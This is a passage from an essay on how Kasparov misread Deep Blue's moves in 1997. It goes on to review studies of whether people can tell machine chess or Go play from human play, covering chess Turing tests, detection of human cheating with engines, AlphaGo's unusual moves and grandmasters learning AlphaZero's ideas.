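| 44...Rd1 in game one | Reportedly, that the machine had seen a distant mate | A bug replaced the move it had chosen | Over-attribution |
| 36.axb5 and 37.Be4 in game two | That no computer could have decided this way | The machine chose both moves by its normal search | Under-attribution |
| 45.Ra6 in game two | That the machine must have ruled out a perpetual check | Its search did not reach the draw | Over-attribution, as too much trust |

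A tendency to see minds in machines could explain Kasparov's reading of the rook move and his resignation, but it should also have made him more willing to believe that Deep Blue had found 37.Be4 by itself. Hurt pride would give him a motive to suspect a human helper, but it does not explain well why he trusted the machine so much that he resigned a game he could have drawn.

Kasparov's wrong model of the machine explains more of his misreading. He thought computers calculated forced lines almost perfectly but judged positions badly. He therefore gave Deep Blue too much credit when the position involved a distant mate or a series of checks, which are matters of calculation, and too little when it blocked a pawn to prevent vague counterplay, which looked like judgement. Keene, writing days after the match, thought Kasparov had let the machine's calculating ability awe him, and used the resignation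 as his example. Kasparov relied on the same model in game six, when he expected Deep Blue to retreat its knight.

Kasparov's experience in 1996 probably made the model harder to give up. The pawn sacrifice had turned out to be calculation, so it was natural to look for a long calculation behind 44...Rd1 as well, though seeing twenty moves ahead is very different from seeing six.

Kasparov resigned partly because Deep Blue had played so well earlier in the game. He inferred from its good judgement that it also calculated well. This is sensible with human opponents, since a grandmaster who has outplayed you all afternoon will probably not overlook a simple draw. But in Deep Blue the two abilities came from different parts of the design, so Benjamin's work on the evaluation could help it find a better plan without making it search any further along a series of checks.

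There is little evidence for the deep-mate theory, so the case for a shared model depends mostly on game two, for which Kasparov explained his reasoning about both the refused pawns and the resignation.

### How unreasonable was the suspicion?

Kasparov had very little information to reason from, partly because the Deep Blue team withheld some on purpose. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* reports that Tan's March 1996 list of possible improvements included a way to disguise the computer's strategy on the board. It is unclear what came of this. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the team's preparations as secret and note that details began to emerge only after the match. One was that Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a very strong backgammon program, had used neural networks to help tune the evaluation. Kasparov had not heard of this work, so it could hardly have raised his estimate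 of Deep Blue.

IBM was both opponent and sponsor, and it also had a lot to gain. Its share price rose by more than $4 after game two, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, and the company valued the match's free publicity at $500 million. This was a fair reason to start with more suspicion than in an ordinary tournament, though it isn't evidence that anyone chose a move for the machine.

A hidden human was also physically possible. Dennett considers a version of the fictional computer HAL that is really a man behind a façade, like the Wizard of Oz. He rejects it because no man could work the controls fast enough. In chess, with about three minutes for each move, a person would have had enough time.

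The changes to the program between games are harder to use in Kasparov's defence, because although they made his evidence less reliable, they also gave him an innocent explanation for the improvement. If IBM had changed the machine's evaluation of positions overnight, as his camp believed, it could have played better the next day without human help during the game.

Suppose these circumstances justified raising the prior for a human helper from 1 percent to 5 percent, while the prior for the stronger machine stayed at 20 percent. After 37.Be4, the probability of a human helper would be about 20 percent. This figure is only illustrative, but it would make Kasparov's request for sealed logs reasonable without justifying his public comparison of his opponents to Maradona.

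## Later evidence on how well people read machine play

Later experiments suggest that Kasparov was not unusual in misreading machine play. When asked whether a computer chose a player's moves, people usually do only a little better than guessing, and experience helps less than most players expect. However, few of these experiments used anyone near Kasparov's level, and none recreated his situation of judging a single machine under great pressure.

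### The first chess Turing tests

Alan Turing's first imitation game, which he described in 1948, used chess. A judge played an unseen opponent and had to say whether it was a person or a machine. According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), Turing chose chess because players can send their moves as text, and he specified that the human should be "a rather poor" player. Otherwise, the judge could have guessed from the opponent's strength alone. Turing reported that the person and the machine were hard to tell apart.

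No computer could yet run Turing's chess program, so he worked out its moves by hand. Haworth (2013), in *Turing, Kasparov and the future*, notes that a modern reconstruction of the program produces different moves from the ones Turing played for it at ten points in one game, beginning with the first move. At a 2012 conference, Kasparov called that first move possibly the earliest case of human interference in a computer's play.

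Friedel, later Kasparov's computer adviser, arranged a more elaborate test in August 1980 for a German television documentary. *A history of cheating in chess (2)* (Friedel, 2011) describes how grandmaster Helmut Pfleger played a roomful of opponents at once in Hamburg. One of them had a radio receiver hidden under his hair and played the moves of Belle, a chess machine in New Jersey. Pfleger lost that game. He says in the original footage, which accompanies ChessBase's *The pioneers of cheating in chess* (2022), that he noticed nothing unusual.

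A few days later Friedel sent five games from the event to experts around the world and asked which one the computer had played. Most of the computer experts chose correctly, but most of the chess experts did not, though Friedel gives no numbers. Kasparov, then 17, was one of the chess players who got it right. He read all five games over dinner and picked out Belle's, explaining that the others contained short-term tactical errors that a computer would never make.

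In 1980 Kasparov correctly picked out the computer by assuming that it wouldn't make simple mistakes. Much the same assumption misled him when he resigned game two in 1997. It was not quite true even in 1980. Haworth's notes on the Belle game mark the machine's 57th move as a blunder that should have lost, but Pfleger missed the win. Kasparov could still identify the computer because the human players made simple mistakes more often. Haworth also notes that neither part of the experiment was strictly a Turing test, since Pfleger didn't know there was anything to detect and Kasparov only read the games afterwards.

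### Telling a program from a person

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a Turing test with 24 players. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents: a person, Maia, a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish, and Stockfish at full strength. Maia is a program trained on millions of online games to choose the move a human would choose. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players could not use timing to tell them apart. The players' average online rating was 1564, an ordinary amateur level.

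| Opponent | Games in which players said "human" | Games in which players said "machine" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 | 75% |

The players correctly identified their opponent as human or machine in 115 of 192 games, or 60 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Answering "machine" every time would have given 75 percent because three of the four opponents were programs, but the players did not know that. They could hardly tell Maia from the person.

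Even when participants judged correctly, they may have relied heavily on playing strength. The human opponent was rated 1136, well below the average participant, and Maia imitated players rated about 1100. The participants mostly beat these two and lost to Stockfish, so they could have done fairly well just by calling strong opponents machines and weak ones human. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also imagine a world champion taking the test, who would think that anyone who outplayed him was very unlikely to be human. Kasparov was in that position in 1997, but he suspected that a person was working with the machine, and this reasoning does not rule that out.

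Stronger participants identified full-strength Stockfish more often, but they also mistook Maia for a human more often. Neither relationship was statistically significant with so few players. If the pattern is real, strong players may be better at recognising human-looking moves without realising that a program can produce them. Kasparov made the same mistake about Deep Blue's refusal of the pawns.

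In 1997 Kasparov thought that passing up material was a human thing to do, but by 2024 players disagreed about what it meant. Eisma and colleagues used a language model to summarise the reasons the participants gave for their answers. Some who called full-strength Stockfish a machine mentioned that it avoided obvious captures, while some who called the weakened version human mentioned that it did not take pieces when it could.

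One reason for the difficulty is that people and programs often choose the same move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, found that versions of Stockfish matched the human player's move 33 to 41 percent of the time. A move that Stockfish would choose should therefore raise the odds that the player is Stockfish by a factor of only about two and a half to three. An unusual move can be much stronger evidence, but only if the observer knows how often each kind of player would make it, which Kasparov did not know for Deep Blue.

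Programs have since become better at imitating people. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their program Maia-3 predicts 57.1 percent of human moves in fast online games, compared with about 52 percent for the original Maia on the same positions. This is only indirect evidence of how hard it is for people to recognise a program, because it measures how well programs predict people's moves.

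The largest trial with human opponents did not test whether people could recognize machine play, because all of them knew they were playing a program. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes 7,483 games played by 2,412 people, mostly against Allie, a program that imitates humans' moves, how long they think and when they resign. Some players wrote that it felt like playing a person. They often complained that it blundered late in the game, although its predictions of human moves were most accurate there. The researchers suggested a proper Turing test. An online trial of *Maia-2* (2024) measured only how often people asked for another game, which they did 41.2 percent of the time with Maia-2 and 40.3 percent with the older Maia.

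Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, connected a language model to a strong chess program and trained the combination on tasks that included imitating human players. They report that its play passed as human in most trials of a similar test. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often real people pass. In the 2024 experiment, for example, Maia passed in 69 percent of its games and the person in 71 percent.

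A move may also impress players mainly because it is unexpected. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a system to predict which moves people would call brilliant. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a strong program rated two moves equally, the system was more likely to predict "brilliant" for the one that a weaker program rated lower. This may help explain why 37.Be4 impressed grandmasters so much.

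### Spotting a computer's help

When a human player secretly uses a computer, opponents face Kasparov's problem in reverse. They expect a person and have to notice a machine.

The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon studied this with his student Jordan von Hippel. They first organised an online tournament for eight players, the strongest rated about 2300. Before each round they told some players that they would receive a program's suggestions at critical moments. In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel explains that players could accuse their opponents after the tournament, gaining a point for a correct accusation and losing one for a false one. Players were paid according to their final scores, so they had reason to be careful.

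PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that the accusations were correct 69 percent of the time. Smerdon compared this with 50 percent for guessing. That comparison is right only if half the possible accusations were true. Players could also keep quiet whenever they were unsure, which guessing at 50 percent doesn't account for.

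The second experiment is better evidence because everyone had to judge every game they saw. Participants looked at seven games from the tournament and said whether one of the players had received help. The set was balanced, so guessing would give about 50 percent. Participants saw how long each move took and how a program evaluated the position, and they could analyse the games with other programs. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings took the test and averaged about 54 percent. Stronger players did somewhat better, but experience mattered more. Even people who had played for over ten years reached only 58 percent. Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got three out of seven.

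Von Hippel lists 45 perfect scores at a time when more than 10,000 people had tried the test. If 10,000 people tossed a coin for each of the seven games, about 78 would get them all right. The comparison is rough because some participants may not have finished, but the perfect scores are no evidence that a small group of experts can reliably spot computer help.

In the tournament, neither the difference in ratings nor the number of computer moves an opponent played made people more suspicious. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent had received help. Smerdon suspects that players want someone else to blame for their bad games. Kasparov's accusation fits this pattern, since it was about a game he had defended passively and resigned too early. But he was also reacting to moves that surprised other grandmasters, so a wish to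 blame someone else can't be the whole explanation.

Players who thought they had faced a cheater also played worse for the rest of the tournament. Most said they felt powerless and that the feeling carried over into later games. This makes it more plausible that Kasparov's suspicions about game two hurt his later play, as he said they did.

Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, studied what makes players suspect an opponent of cheating. They had 24 players rated between 2100 and 2500 play short online matches, some with a program's help and some without, and interviewed them afterwards. Players became suspicious when an opponent made incomprehensible moves, used time erratically or played at an inconsistent level. Kasparov also cited inconsistency in his argument about game two.

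The players' existing beliefs also mattered. Those who were getting help assumed others might be too, and they suspected opponents who were playing honestly. Only one player without help suspected anyone. The findings are preliminary and come from interviews, so they don't show how often players guessed correctly. But they fit the earlier example of the open-minded observer and the sceptic.

Statistics can mislead people in the same way. In 2006, grandmaster Veselin Topalov's manager accused Topalov's opponent, Kramnik, of using the chess program Fritz 9 because so many of Kramnik's moves matched the program's. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, tried to reproduce the figures and mostly could not. He told the Los Angeles Times (*A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human*, 2022) that the tool behind them was heavily biased towards finding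 cheating.

People can also make the opposite mistake and admire a computer's moves as a human's. Friedel (2011), in *A history of cheating in chess (3)*, recalls a German amateur rated below 2000 who won a strong tournament ahead of grandmasters. In January 1999 Kasparov and other top players were asking who he was and how he had won with such "wonderfully courageous attacking chess". An investigation later found that he had used "unconventional methods", and the moves they admired had apparently come from a computer.

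### AlphaGo's strange moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Two moments in the match resemble Kasparov's misreading of Deep Blue's moves.

On move 37 of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals would normally consider too far out to be efficient. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. The part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and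 experts came to admire the move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, say that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

The experts at first underestimated AlphaGo, because they mistook its move 37, a good move, for an error. Deep Blue's 37.Be4 had looked too human for a computer, which gave Kasparov a reason to suspect a hidden human. The experts had no such reason, because AlphaGo's move looked like something no human would play.

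Lee had lost the first three games when he found a brilliant move in the centre of the board, move 78 of game four. AlphaGo answered badly, played weak moves from about move 87 to move 101, and eventually resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on Twitter that the mistake was move 79, but that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed at around 70 percent until it collapsed at about move 87. A common explanation for the weak moves is that AlphaGo chose the move with the best calculated chance of winning. Once it was behind, that could be a move that worked only if Lee overlooked an obvious reply.

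By then spectators had good reason to be patient with AlphaGo's strange moves, since they had seen one turn out to be excellent two games earlier. Nobody seems to have recorded how many observers thought the weak moves were deep, or for how long. AlphaGo played only about eight of them in that run, and Hassabis wrote during the game that the program was in trouble, so people following his messages could have held that view only briefly. Kasparov's team had no comparable information about the rook move in game one.

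The two cases differ slightly, because AlphaGo's weak moves came from its normal way of choosing moves, not from a bug.

### Do people credit machines with intentions?

Psychologists have studied this question more directly with robots. In 2019 Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people series of photographs of a humanoid robot and asked them to choose between explanations of its behaviour based on its mechanism and explanations based on what it wanted or believed, as in Dennett's intentional stance. People leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanations but chose a fair number of the mental ones. So they do not automatically see a mind in a machine, even one that looks somewhat human.

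How people interpret an action depends a lot on what they expect. Eisma and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues in which people watched a self-driving car pass. Some thought hard braking showed that a human was driving, because a computer would always be cautious. Others thought it showed that a computer had detected something late because of its limited sensors. In Warwick and Shah's 2015 chatbot study, some judges took a joke as a computer's attempt to seem human. These people had different theories about machines, each of which could explain what they saw. Kasparov's theory about computers shaped his reading of Deep Blue in the same way.

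Whether expertise reduces these errors is less clear. Judging by Smerdon's test, it seems to help chess players only slightly, and in Friedel's 1980 experiment knowing about computers helped more than knowing about chess. None of the chess experiments compared the answers of a group that was told how the program worked with those of a group that wasn't.

### Learning to predict AlphaZero

The closest thing to such a test involved AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. The grandmasters first solved positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

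| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Going by the numbers of positions, each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 at each stage. Together they matched AlphaZero on about 13 of 52 positions before studying its calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster got one more answer right. No comparison group attempted both sets without seeing the calculations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the second set.

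The researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar ideas, so the low scores at the start don't mean that grandmasters can predict only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in ordinary games. They do show that some of the best players in the world often fail to find a strong program's move even when they know there is something to look for. In one position AlphaZero moved its bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's ended up, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing the calculations.

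In the final stage, the grandmasters also often considered AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. Knowing how a machine plays may therefore not be enough if the player still trusts human principles more.

In every position in the study, AlphaZero's move had a real idea behind it. To find out whether the grandmasters would also see cleverness where there was none, the researchers would have had to present some random moves as AlphaZero's. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have tested how experts interpret moves caused by a software fault. Researchers could easily replace a few of a strong program's moves with random legal ones, show the games to grandmasters, and ask how likely each strange move was to be a malfunction.

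The 2024 experiment gives a hint of how people interpret a machine's bad moves, because its weakened Stockfish was designed to play an inferior move sometimes. Participants used words such as "strange" and "random" more often against it than against any other opponent, and they did not generally think its odd moves were deep. But they were amateurs playing an unidentified opponent in a five-minute game. Kasparov's team knew the move came from the most powerful chess computer built up to then, and they had all night to find a reason for it.
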